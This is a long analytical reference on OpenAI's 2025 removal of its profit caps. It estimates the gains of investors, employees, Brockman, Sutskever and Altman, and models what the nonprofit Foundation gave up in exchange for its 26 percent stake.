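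The gain is also less secure than it looks in SoftBank's accounts. SoftBank borrowed heavily to buy the shares, and it would still owe the money if OpenAI's valuation fell. It borrowed the whole $10 billion of its first 2026 payment on the day it paid, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). By October it had repaid those short-term loans, partly by selling bonds, but in August it had borrowed another $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. SoftBank's share price has fallen by more than half since its peak in June, partly because investors worry about this debt, 观点新媒体 reports. On 20 November it fell by as much as 16.6 percent during the day.

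### Amazon, Nvidia and other buyers since the exchange

In the March 2026 round, Amazon promised $50 billion, and SoftBank and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, promised $30 billion each. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. The caps had been removed five months earlier, so the three investors paid the price of uncapped shares and gained nothing extra on these shares from the removal.

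Their shares have still gained about 45 percent on paper. If Amazon and Nvidia have paid in full, their new stakes are worth about $73 billion and $44 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation, for gains of $23 billion and $14 billion (calculated). SoftBank had the best timing. It paid its last $10 billion on 1 October at the March price, and a month later those shares were worth about $14.5 billion. These gains are uncertain because few buyers have paid the new price.

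The timing of SoftBank's payments also helps explain why Microsoft's reported stake was still about 25 percent in the year to June 2026. SoftBank paid a third of its $30 billion in April and the rest in July and October, so OpenAI cannot have received the full $122 billion by June.

The price these buyers paid would make little sense under the old payout order. Rolfes calculates that a valuation of $852 billion implies free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) of about $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030. If OpenAI paid out $100 billion a year, it would reach the old caps of about $250 billion in two and a half years, and nearly everything after that would go to the charity. OpenAI could have offered new investors new caps, but each one would have further delayed the charity's payments.

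Rolfes doubts that OpenAI can earn so much, since the company doesn't expect positive cash flow before 2030. If Rolfes is right, investors who bought shares in 2026 will lose money with or without caps. Amazon and Nvidia may still do well, because they also sell to OpenAI. They are among the suppliers to which OpenAI has committed about $1.2 trillion in total for chips and data centres, and they will keep what they earn on those sales even if their OpenAI shares lose value.

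## What employees gained

Current and former employees held roughly a quarter of OpenAI after the exchange, about as much as the charity. Their shares are worth around $250 billion at the latest valuation, and they have also sold about $16.5 billion worth for cash. Many of them received their units when OpenAI was worth a tiny fraction of its current value, so a cap could have cost them a great deal. The terms of their caps are not public, but on the best available reading, between $73 billion and $132 billion of their current wealth is above the old limit (calculated).

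### Profit participation units

OpenAI's employees held capped profit participation units, which Sherwood News contrasts with the stock and options that companies traditionally grant. OpenAI had no profits to share, so in practice employees could turn their units into money only by selling them.

Employees told the American tax authority that each new grant was worth $0, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The units did have value, but American tax rules generally let staff value a right to purely future profits at nothing on the day they receive it, because they would get nothing if the company closed that day. When they later sell, they typically pay capital gains tax, while the restricted stock units that OpenAI now grants may be taxed as ordinary income, according to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity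 at OpenAI* (2026), a brochure from a wealth adviser seeking clients among the staff.

Under the April 2023 agreement that OpenAI used for staff units, employees' units vested (became theirs to keep) over four years. A quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments over the next three years.

Employees could lose even vested units. Those who left had 60 days to sign a release giving up all legal claims against the company, or OpenAI would cancel their units. The release that OpenAI (2024) sent to departing staff also barred them from disparaging the company, and it let OpenAI take back the units of anyone who broke the terms. OpenAI could buy out former employees at any time at "fair market value", which was worrying because they had just reported a value of $0. It also decided who could sell in a tender offer, how much they could sell and at what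 price. Former employees couldn't inspect the accounts themselves, but they could pay an accounting firm to check whether OpenAI had paid what it owed.

OpenAI gave up several of these powers in 2024, after the exit terms leaked. In May it apologised and stopped making departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise the company. In June it promised not to force buyouts, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

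### Whether the units had a cap

OpenAI's 2019 announcement said that returns for "investors and employees are capped". *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes that sentence but says it is still unclear how employee equity works. There are three different accounts of how it works.

Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts the earliest employees under the same 100-times cap as the earliest investors. Sacra, which sells company research, doesn't explain where the employee figure comes from. Descriptions of OpenAI job offers from 2023 give a much lower limit of ten times a unit's value when it was granted. Kahn describes a shared cap of about $150 billion for employees and other investors.

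A ten-times cap is hard to reconcile with how the units sold. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2024 that it had always offered eligible current and former staff the same price. By then OpenAI was valued at over $80 billion, up from a reported $1 billion in 2019, so the oldest units were worth far more than ten times their original value. Nobody would pay full price for a unit with almost nothing left to collect. Under the 2023 agreement, a unit's economic terms pass to the buyer unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, so a sale wouldn't normally have reset the cap. Either the early units had no such cap, or OpenAI waived it for the buyers.

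The shared cap has the best source, since it comes from documents that investors saw. It could still have existed alongside individual limits.

### What the exchange did to the price of a unit

The October 2025 exchange seems to have raised the price of a unit. Staff had sold units for about $430 each in a tender offer at the start of that month. By mid-November each share had a fair market value of about $483, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025). The source believed the value rose partly because OpenAI no longer owed its nonprofit as much in potential future profits.

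The 12 percent rise in the price of a unit is the closest thing to a direct observation of the caps' value. OpenAI's total valuation was $500 billion both before and after the exchange, so the rise suggests that unit holders ended up with more of the company than the buyers in early October had assumed. For a 26 percent stake, the gain comes to about $14 billion (calculated).

This evidence is still weak, because it depends on one unnamed person and $483 sounds like an appraisal rather than a sale price. The $14 billion could also understate what the caps were worth, because buyers had presumably already paid for most of the change.

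### The employees' total stake

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives no separate figure for employees' stake. Two unreliable web posts put it at 25 or 26 percent, which may be slightly too high for the date of the exchange because staff had just sold 1.3 percent of the company in the October tender offer. Subtracting that from the lower figure gives about 24 percent.

| Date and valuation | Employees' stake | Value |
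|---|---|---|
| October 2025, $500 billion | 24 to 26 percent | $120 to $130 billion |
| March 2026, $852 billion | 21 to 22 percent | $175 to $190 billion |
| November 2026, $1.25 trillion | 20 to 21 percent | $245 to $265 billion |

These figures are calculated. The last row subtracts the shares that staff sold in August 2026, and none of the rows includes new grants.

Employees held only 19 to 20 percent of OpenAI in the April 2026 shareholder table, about 6.5 percentage points below the 26 percent reported in October. Dilution in the March round accounts for roughly 3.5 points of the fall, and the October tender offer accounts for another 1.3 if the 26 percent didn't yet reflect it. The remaining 1.7 points probably come from a difference in counting, as the table may have listed some former employees in another category.

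New grants, however, add to employees' stake. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's stock pay equals about 46 percent of its annual revenue. On revenue of $25 billion a year, that would be about $11.6 billion of new stock annually, or 1.4 percent of the company at the March valuation (calculated). Employees' actual stake is therefore probably somewhat larger than the table above shows, but the extra shares are pay for new work and are unrelated to the end of the caps.

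### Cash from share sales

| Sale | Valuation | Amount sold | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tender offers, 2021 to March 2024 | over $80 billion by the last one | about $1.2 billion (calculated) | $10 million, or $2 million for former staff, in at least two of them |
| SoftBank, late 2024 | $157 billion | $1.5 billion | $10 million |
| SoftBank, early 2025 | unknown | about $0.24 billion | unknown |
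| Tender offer, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million |
| Buyback by OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | about $7 billion | unknown |

The first three rows add up to the "nearly $3 billion" that The Information counted in staff sales since 2021. SoftBank bought more than half of those shares by value. The whole table totals about $16.5 billion, excluding any sales employees arranged privately. This money came from investors or OpenAI's own cash, not from profits, so none of it counted towards the profit caps.

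For years, former staff had worse terms than current staff. They usually sold months later, and those who had joined a competitor could sell only in separate private deals. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to show everyone in a tender offer the same confidential information. The June 2024 policy put all sellers under the same limit, but gave current employees priority if staff wanted to sell more than investors would buy. That priority mattered in SoftBank's late 2024 purchase, at $210 a unit. Every eligible current employee could sell the full $10 million, but Fortune (2024) reported that former employees could be sure of selling only $2 million. About 400 people qualified, all of whom had received their equity more than two years earlier.

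In the far larger October 2025 sale, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion in shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*. AP News' *OpenAI now worth $500 billion* (2025) gives the same total. Both rely on unnamed sources, but later Wall Street Journal reporting supports the figure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* relays the Journal's finding that more than 600 people took part and about 75 sold the maximum of $30 million. Those 75 must have received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, while everyone else averaged a little over $8 million (calculated).

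OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but about a third of that went unsold. Newsio (2025) reported that people inside the company took this as a vote of confidence. Staff also had a more specific reason to wait, because the exchange that would free their units from the caps was only weeks away. Shares sold for $30 million that October would now be worth more than $60 million (calculated).

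In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in investors, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. It paid the March round's price. At November's valuation the shares would be worth about $10.2 billion, so the sellers gave up roughly $3.2 billion to the remaining shareholders, including the charity (calculated). Anthropic's employees seem to have been more reluctant to sell. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports that they sold less than investors had offered to buy earlier in the year, possibly because some expected a better price after a stock market listing.

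Some of the staff's wealth will go to charities. In November 2025 OpenAI held its first donation round since 2022, which was also open to former employees. *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that several sellers moved their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money to be given to charity later.

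### How much of the gain came from lifting the caps

Most of the employees' gain came from OpenAI's rising value, which also raised the price of capped units. That price roughly doubled, from $210 in late 2024 to $430 in October 2025, before the exchange. The shared cap of $150 billion is the best starting point for estimating how much employees gained from the lifting of the caps.

Employees and investors held 47 percent of OpenAI at the exchange. One of the web posts assigns 19 percent to the investors of 2024 and 2025, so the units under that cap apparently made up the other 28 percent or so. Employees held about nine tenths of those units.

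| Date | Value of the units under the shared cap | Above a cap of $150 billion | Above the cap if it rose 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $140 billion | nothing | nothing |
| March 2026 | $204 billion | $54 billion | nothing |
| November 2026 | $297 billion | $147 billion | $81 billion |

All the figures are calculated. The employees' gain of $73 billion to $132 billion is nine tenths of the last row. This estimate assumes that the shared $150 billion cap also covered units granted after January 2023. If OpenAI raised the cap to cover those units, the gain is smaller. As with Microsoft, the table compares today's share price with a limit on cash that OpenAI might not have paid out for a decade.

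Employees' gains were very unequal, as two hypothetical employees show. Neither has sold anything, and all their units have vested. The first joined in 2019 and received units worth $200,000. The Decoder reports that the earliest shares have risen more than a hundredfold, so her units were worth perhaps $20 million at the exchange. The second joined in late 2024 and received $1 million of units at $210 each. At $483 each, they were worth $2.3 million. Both holdings have since grown about 2.1 times.

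| | Hired in 2019 | Hired in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value when granted | $0.2 million | $1 million |
| Value in November 2026 | $42 million | $4.8 million |
| Part above a cap of 100 times | $22 million | nothing |
| Part above a cap of ten times | $40 million | nothing |
| Part above the shared $150 billion cap | $21 million | $2.4 million |

Individual caps could have limited only the early employee's payout. The 2024 hire's units would have had to double in value again to reach even the ten-times limit. A shared cap would have reduced both employees' payouts in proportion, because it lowers the payout on every unit.

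Even then, the newer employee probably didn't get a windfall. Companies usually set grants in dollars, and OpenAI used a price of $210, the same as in the October 2024 funding round, when investors had already priced in the end of the caps. Her $1 million therefore bought fewer units than it would have at a capped price. The early employee's grant wasn't reduced in this way, because in 2019 OpenAI had only just introduced the cap and nobody was pricing in its end.

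### Whether OpenAI needed uncapped shares to hire

OpenAI competes for researchers with Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, whose stock has no ceiling. Its stock awards average $1.5 million per employee, according to Fortune's 2026 article. A candidate with two offers of similar size would sensibly prefer ordinary shares to a capped right to profits that may never come. If OpenAI succeeds and an employee's units reach their cap, she gains nothing more by staying to make the company more valuable, and she has a good reason to sell them and leave.

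OpenAI became the leading AI company while paying its staff in capped units, so there is only weak evidence that it had to lift the caps to attract and keep them. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes staff selling these units to investors in 2023, when competition for talent was already fierce. That November, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* links their preference for a more conventional start-up to equity that stood to be worth millions. If that link is right, capped units were already a powerful incentive.

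The employee grievances that CNBC and Field describe concern clawbacks, unequal access to tender offers and the long wait to donate shares. At least in public, employees complained about these more than about the caps. OpenAI could fix all of these problems without changing the caps, and it fixed several of them before October 2025.

Some people joined OpenAI because of its nonprofit structure. In April 2025, twelve former employees told a federal court that OpenAI was betraying the mission that had attracted them (Fortune, 2025). They were a small, self-selected group who had already left, so their views are weak evidence of what mattered to the people OpenAI was trying to recruit by then.

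OpenAI has kept adding incentives since the exchange. In December 2025 it dropped its rule that no equity vests in an employee's first year. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) attributes the change to competition with other laboratories for scarce engineers. Uncapped shares may well have helped OpenAI compete, but they were evidently not enough.

The hiring argument is much stronger for new grants than for old ones. A new employee who received units at a $500 billion valuation with a ten-times cap would not have reached the cap until OpenAI was worth at least $5 trillion. If that still put candidates off, OpenAI could have tried to negotiate uncapped shares for new staff alone. Lifting the cap on units from 2019 mostly raised the reward for work already done. Some holders had left years before, so OpenAI had no need to retain them.

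## What OpenAI's leaders gained

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, owned shares worth nearly $30 billion in May 2026. They would be worth about $44 billion at the latest valuation (calculated). Sam Altman, the chief executive, owns no shares directly, so he gained almost nothing when the caps ended. Most of what the public knows about both men's finances comes from their testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the lawsuit failed because the jury found Musk had filed it too late.

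### Greg Brockman's $30 billion

Brockman testified on 4 May 2026. Pressed by Musk's lawyer on the value of his stake, he first agreed that it was above $20 billion and then that it was "closer to $30 billion", according to Quartz. He had put none of his own money into OpenAI, Newsday (2026) reports. He also admitted that he never made a $100,000 donation he had pledged in 2015 to help attract other donors, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026).

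Brockman's $30 billion stake was about 3.5 percent of the company (calculated) at the price of the March funding round, the latest at the time. It was also about a sixth of what current and former employees held, if the estimates of their stake include his.

Brockman testified that he received the stake in 2018 and took no part in the board vote that approved it, according to Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* (2026). It is unclear which directors voted. The 2018 date is surprisingly early. The for-profit arm apparently dates only from November of that year, so the board either approved the stake within weeks of the founding or promised it to Brockman before the company existed.

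Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, focused on an August 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The founders were then arguing about how to set up a for-profit company and how much of it Musk should control. Brockman and another founder, Ilya Sutskever, proposed a split that would have given Musk a bare majority and each of them 11 percent, according to Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site. The founders never carried out the proposal.

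Brockman told the jury that he had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or part ways with him, and that he wouldn't care which he chose if he could reach a billion dollars. Molo then asked why he hadn't given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Molo repeated the question several times, and the judge said Brockman "hasn't really answered the question", according to the Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald, *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion*. Brockman eventually conceded that he had not given the money back. He'd had at least one chance to give some of it, in November 2025, when OpenAI let staff donate shares to charity.

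Brockman said in his defence that pay was "certainly secondary to the mission" and that he and his colleagues had created "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history". He credited the nonprofit's wealth to the "blood, sweat and tears" of the people who had built OpenAI since Musk left. OpenAI said the same day that the Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion, nearly seven times Brockman's.

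Brockman is right that the same work made his stake and the Foundation's valuable. But that doesn't explain why his should be so large, since the Foundation's shares would have risen just as fast if he had owned fewer. The date of the grant is better evidence for his account of his motives, because in 2018 OpenAI was a research laboratory with no product like ChatGPT, and a stake in it could easily have ended up worthless. The journal shows that he also thought about getting rich, but he could still have cared more about the mission.

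In 2017 Altman also gave Brockman a stake, worth $10 million at the time, in his family office (the private company that manages Altman's investments). The head of Musk's family office warned in an email that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam" as a result, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that." He also owns part of the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, which both have dealings with OpenAI.

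### Ilya Sutskever's $7 billion

Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, helped remove Altman as chief executive for a few days in 2023 and has since left the company. He testified on 11 May 2026 that his stake was worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). It had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

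That rise of about 40 percent is close to the 46 percent rise in OpenAI's share price between the exchange and the March round, so Sutskever seems to have kept most or all of his shares over those months. The table applies the same price changes to Brockman's stake and assumes that neither man has sold anything since testifying.

| Date | OpenAI's valuation | Brockman's stake | Sutskever's stake |
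|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | $500 billion | about $20 billion (calculated) | about $5 billion (testimony) |
| May 2026 | $852 billion | nearly $30 billion (testimony) | about $7 billion (testimony) |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about $44 billion (calculated) | about $10 billion (calculated) |

Sutskever's stake is less than a quarter of Brockman's, although the 2017 proposal would have given them equal shares. The reason isn't public. He may have received fewer units, sold some in the tender offers, or lost unvested units when he left.

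### Whether they gained from lifting the caps

Musk's lawyer contrasted Brockman's $30 billion with the $1 billion mentioned in his journal. Measuring what Brockman gained from the end of the caps requires comparing the $30 billion with the most his old units could have paid him, a figure nobody has published. Neither Brockman's cap nor Sutskever's came up in press accounts of Brockman's testimony.

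Both men probably had a profit cap, since the 2019 announcement of the caps included employees. Brockman's can't have been a multiple of the money he put in, because he put in none and the cap would have been zero. It could have been a multiple of what his units were worth when he received them, or he may have had only a part of the shared $150 billion cap. The table shows how much of each stake would be above the old limit under different assumptions.

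| Assumed cap | Brockman: part of $44 billion above the cap | Sutskever: part of $10 billion above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | nothing | nothing |
| Shared $150 billion cap, rising 20 percent a year | $12 billion | $3 billion |
| Shared $150 billion cap, no increases | $22 billion | $5 billion |
| 100 times the value when granted | $23 billion | $5 billion |
| Ten times the value when granted | $42 billion | nearly $10 billion |

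All amounts use the November 2026 valuation. The last two rows assume the units had risen exactly a hundredfold by the time of the exchange. The earliest units had reportedly risen more, so the gains in those rows could be larger.

The ten-times cap is the least likely of these, and the shared cap is the best supported. If the shared cap applied to Brockman, he has $12 billion to $22 billion of his current wealth only because OpenAI lifted the caps. Under the 100-times cap, the figure is close to $22 billion.

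These gains are recent. When OpenAI lifted the caps in October 2025, Brockman's $20 billion was within the shared cap and roughly at the 100-times cap. By the time he testified, at most $8 billion of his $30 billion was above the shared cap (calculated). If that cap had been rising by 20 percent a year, none of the $30 billion was above it. So the shared cap would have allowed Brockman most of the fortune Molo questioned him about, provided OpenAI eventually made enough profit to pay it.

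At today's price, Brockman and Sutskever probably gained from the lifting of the caps. Proving this would require their contracts, and if OpenAI's value fell by about half, the gain would disappear under every cap in the table except the ten-times one.

### Altman's missing stake

On the day of the exchange, OpenAI said that Altman would not receive a stake in the restructured company (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*). Altman testified in May 2026 that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he was running when he co-founded OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he also said he had donated $3.75 million to the nonprofit when it began and had given early employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that". Those interests may include the stake in his family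 office he gave to Brockman, which was worth 2.7 times the donation.

Altman's interest through Y Combinator is small. The Y Combinator fund that invested in OpenAI's first round has a stake worth an estimated $600 million to $800 million. If Altman owned 1 percent of that fund, his share would be worth $6 million to $8 million, and even 10 percent would be worth at most $80 million (calculated). The fund's stake also appears to be below its $1 billion cap, so he probably hasn't gained anything through the fund from the cap being lifted yet.

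Altman's indirect interest in OpenAI is small, but it caused him some trouble in court. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, which was accurate about direct ownership but left out the indirect interest. Molo used this omission to challenge his truthfulness, The Mendocino Voice reports.

OpenAI considered paying Sam Altman in shares. In September 2024, as its first restructuring plan became public, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the company could grant him 7 percent, worth about $10 billion. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the board had discussed whether equity for Altman would benefit the company and its mission, but said that "no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made". Altman told employees that there were no plans to give him a "giant equity stake", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024).

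These statements ruled out a decision in 2024 but not a later one. A source quoted in another Fortune article (2024) guessed that Altman would let the new structure settle in before the board and shareholders considered what he should get. The article also described a 7 percent stake as in line with comparable cases.

A shareholder table that circulated in April 2026 revived the question of whether Altman would receive an equity grant, because his entry reads "None/Pending", according to The VC Corner. The table is weak evidence that a grant was coming, since it is an outsider's estimate and its compiler may have based "pending" only on the reports from 2024.

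Altman's most recent statement comes from a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026. According to *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026), he said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI and that turning down equity had been a mistake. He said people don't expect a chief executive to work without a stake, so his lack of one had become a "big trust-destroying thing".

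OpenAI does not appear to have announced any grant or proposal between then and early December 2026. If it makes one before going public, it will have to disclose his holding in its S-1.

Altman campaigned to end the caps, but as a shareholder he has so far gained very little from their removal. That counts against the idea that he campaigned to make his own units more valuable. He might still benefit later, because a board can now pay him in ordinary shares with no limit on their value.

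### Altman's holdings in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman has made his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion, by investing in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. A document that Molo showed in court lists the fair market value of Altman's holdings in nine such companies on 31 December 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

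| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Known dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | fusion power | $1.7 billion | agreement in 2024 on future energy, larger deal under discussion in 2026 |
| Stripe | financial software | $633 million | a deal, terms not reported |
| Retro Biosciences | anti-ageing medicine | $258 million | a deal, terms not reported |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
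| Reddit | online forums | sold by the end of 2025, worth over $600 million in 2024 | content partnership in May 2024 |

The three largest stakes total about $2.6 billion, roughly two thirds of Forbes' estimate of his wealth (calculated). The other companies on the list make staff-management software, AI devices, AI software and medicines.

The Cerebras deal is the largest in the table, but Altman's stake in the company is tiny. His stake in Helion matters much more to him. Investors have valued Helion at $5.4 billion, and his stake is about 31 percent of that (calculated). Helion has no revenue, so a large customer could greatly increase its value. If a contract with OpenAI raised that value by only 10 percent, Altman would gain about $170 million, probably far more than his interest through Y Combinator is worth.

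Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. But he said that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal. Recusing himself was better than taking part in the final decision, but the board was considering the idea because he had recommended it. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies explored the larger deal.

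Molo also said that Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks with Reddit. Altman answered that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. Ten Republican state attorneys general have asked the securities regulator to examine OpenAI's documents closely before the company sells shares to the public. A U.S. House committee has asked Altman how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest.

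The profit caps never limited what Altman could earn from his stakes in OpenAI's suppliers, just as they never limited what Microsoft could earn from selling computing power. Removing the caps may have helped those suppliers a little by making it easier for OpenAI to raise money for energy and chips, but the same is true of suppliers in which Altman has no stake.

### What a grant to Altman would cost the Foundation

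If OpenAI paid Altman in new shares, everyone else's percentage would fall. The next table shows the effect of a grant that left him with 1 percent of the company, at the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion.

| Holder | Before the grant | After the grant | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 22.9 percent | 22.7 percent | $2.9 billion less |
| Foundation | 22.1 percent | 21.9 percent | $2.8 billion less |
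| Employees and other investors at the exchange | 39.9 percent | 39.5 percent | $5.0 billion less |
| Buyers of new shares since then | 15.1 percent | 14.9 percent | $1.9 billion less |
| Altman | none | 1 percent | $12.5 billion more |

These figures are calculated and rounded. Brockman would lose about $440 million.

A 1 percent grant would also take about $0.3 billion (calculated) off the value of the Foundation's $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, if those rights cover a fixed number of shares.

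The Foundation would therefore bear about 22 cents of every dollar granted to Altman, and the other shareholders would bear the rest. The 7 percent stake reported in 2024 would now be worth $87.5 billion and would cost the Foundation about $19 billion. A grant worth $10 billion, the stake's reported value at the time, would be 0.8 percent of the company today and would cost the Foundation about $2.2 billion (calculated).

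Under the old payout order, who bore the cost of a grant to Altman would have depended on OpenAI's profits. Suppose he had received capped units that could pay him up to $12.5 billion, on top of everyone else's caps. If profits had never been large enough to reach the caps, he would have shared the 49 percent that went to employees and other investors, and the Foundation would have lost nothing. If profits had far exceeded all the caps, the whole $12.5 billion would have come from the Foundation. A grant of ordinary shares costs the Foundation something in both cases, but much less than the full amount.

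The cost also depends on where the shares come from. Companies often reserve shares for staff pay and count them in the total before anyone receives them. If Altman's shares came from such a reserve, the Foundation's percentage might not change, but OpenAI would have fewer shares left for other staff and might have to create more.

Shareholders would break even on granting Altman 1 percent of OpenAI if the grant made the company about 1 percent more valuable, for example by persuading him to stay. Keeping him could easily be worth that much, since nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit when the board removed him. But he has run OpenAI for years without a stake, and he told Vanity Fair that he does the job because it is interesting and has a large impact, so the board might pay him billions to do what he would have done anyway.

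The Foundation would have some say, since it appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI Group. Altman is a director, so he would have to stay out of the vote, as Brockman says he did in 2018.

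## How much of the gains came out of the charity's claim

The charity gave up all profit above the caps in exchange for 26 percent of OpenAI. Under the caps known from the 2023 documents, it loses from the trade if OpenAI pays out more than about $327 billion in total. If the caps had grown to $1 trillion by the time of the payouts, it loses only if total payouts exceed about $1.35 trillion.

### A simple model of the trade

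These figures come from this reference's own model, which uses two quantities. V is all the profit OpenAI ever pays out, and C is the sum of everyone's caps. Under the old rules, the charity would have received V minus C, or nothing if C was larger. It now receives 26 percent of V, plus any shares from the warrant, which the model leaves out at first.

The old claim and the new shares pay the same amount when V − C = 0.26V, which means V = C / 0.74. The charity does better with its shares below that threshold and worse above it. Every dollar paid out beyond the caps would have gone entirely to the charity, and it now gets 26 cents. In return it gets 26 cents of every dollar below the caps, where it used to get almost nothing. (The old payout order did give it about 2 percent at that stage, which the model ignores.)

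The lower value of C is $242 billion, the sum of Microsoft's $92 billion and the $150 billion for other investors and employees. Using the $261 billion total from Musk's lawyers instead would raise the threshold only from $327 billion to $353 billion. Matt Levine's widely cited $272 billion is not an independent check on these totals, because he guessed that Microsoft's cap was ten times its investment and wrote in the same Money Stuff column, *Who Owns OpenAI?* (2024), that he had no idea what the cap was.

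The higher value, $1 trillion, is an assumption that allows for later investors and the 20 percent yearly increase in the caps. Investors put in about $46.6 billion in the rounds of October 2024 and March 2025. If their returns were capped at six times their money, the lowest cap known for any OpenAI investor, they could have collected up to $280 billion, bringing the total to $522 billion. Raising every cap by 20 percent a year for four years would then have brought the total to $1.08 trillion.

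| OpenAI pays out in total (V) | Old claim, caps of $242 billion | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | New 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | nothing | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $258 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | $610 billion | nothing | $222 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $1,008 billion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,758 billion | $4,000 billion | $1,300 billion |

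All the amounts here are calculated. If OpenAI is worth $852 billion, the charity is either $388 billion worse off or $222 billion better off, depending on what the caps total. At $5 trillion, it loses at least $2.7 trillion with either total. The charity gave up most of the value in the largest outcomes in exchange for a share of the smaller ones.

That share of the smaller outcomes matters because a charity can do more good with some money in every case than with an enormous sum in a few. The charity may also be able to use the money sooner. A year before the exchange, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* described a reported plan for the nonprofit to fund its work by selling shares or borrowing against them. The Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to the tax filing quoted by Slashdot. IT之家 reports that by December 2026 it had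 approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. The model leaves out any benefit from having money sooner, because it counts a dollar in 2040 the same as a dollar today.

Three rows of the table use past or present valuations of OpenAI, which are lower than V because they discount for delay. If OpenAI paid everything out in ten years and shareholders required a 10 percent annual return until then, today's $1.25 trillion valuation would correspond to a V of about $3.2 trillion, well above both thresholds. But by then, twelve yearly increases on every cap would have raised their total from $522 billion to $4.7 trillion, and the charity's old claim would again be worth almost nothing. So we can't tell from today's valuation whether OpenAI will end up above or below the threshold.

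### When the others' gain equals the charity's loss

For any fixed payout V, the other holders gain exactly what the charity loses. If OpenAI pays out $852 billion and the caps total $242 billion, the other holders receive $630 billion, up from $242 billion under the old rules. The $388 billion difference comes out of the charity's share.

This stops being true if the exchange itself made OpenAI more valuable. Suppose OpenAI would have paid out $852 billion with the caps but pays out $1 trillion without them. The charity then receives $260 billion instead of $610 billion. The other holders gain $498 billion, of which $350 billion comes from the charity's loss and $148 billion from the larger total payout.

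A reader replying to Zvi argued that nobody can tell whether the charity lost at all, since it may own a smaller share of a more valuable company. The reader expected the restructuring to help OpenAI expand faster and win more of the market. The reasoning is sound, but the charity avoids a loss only if the restructuring makes OpenAI much more valuable.

| V if the caps had stayed | Charity's old claim | V needed for 26 percent to match it | Growth needed |
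|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $258 billion | $992 billion | 2.0 times |
| $852 billion | $610 billion | $2.3 trillion | 2.8 times |
| $5 trillion | $4,758 billion | $18.3 trillion | 3.7 times |

These figures are for caps of $242 billion. With caps of $1 trillion, the exchange wouldn't need to raise V in the first two rows, but it would still have to triple V in the last row.

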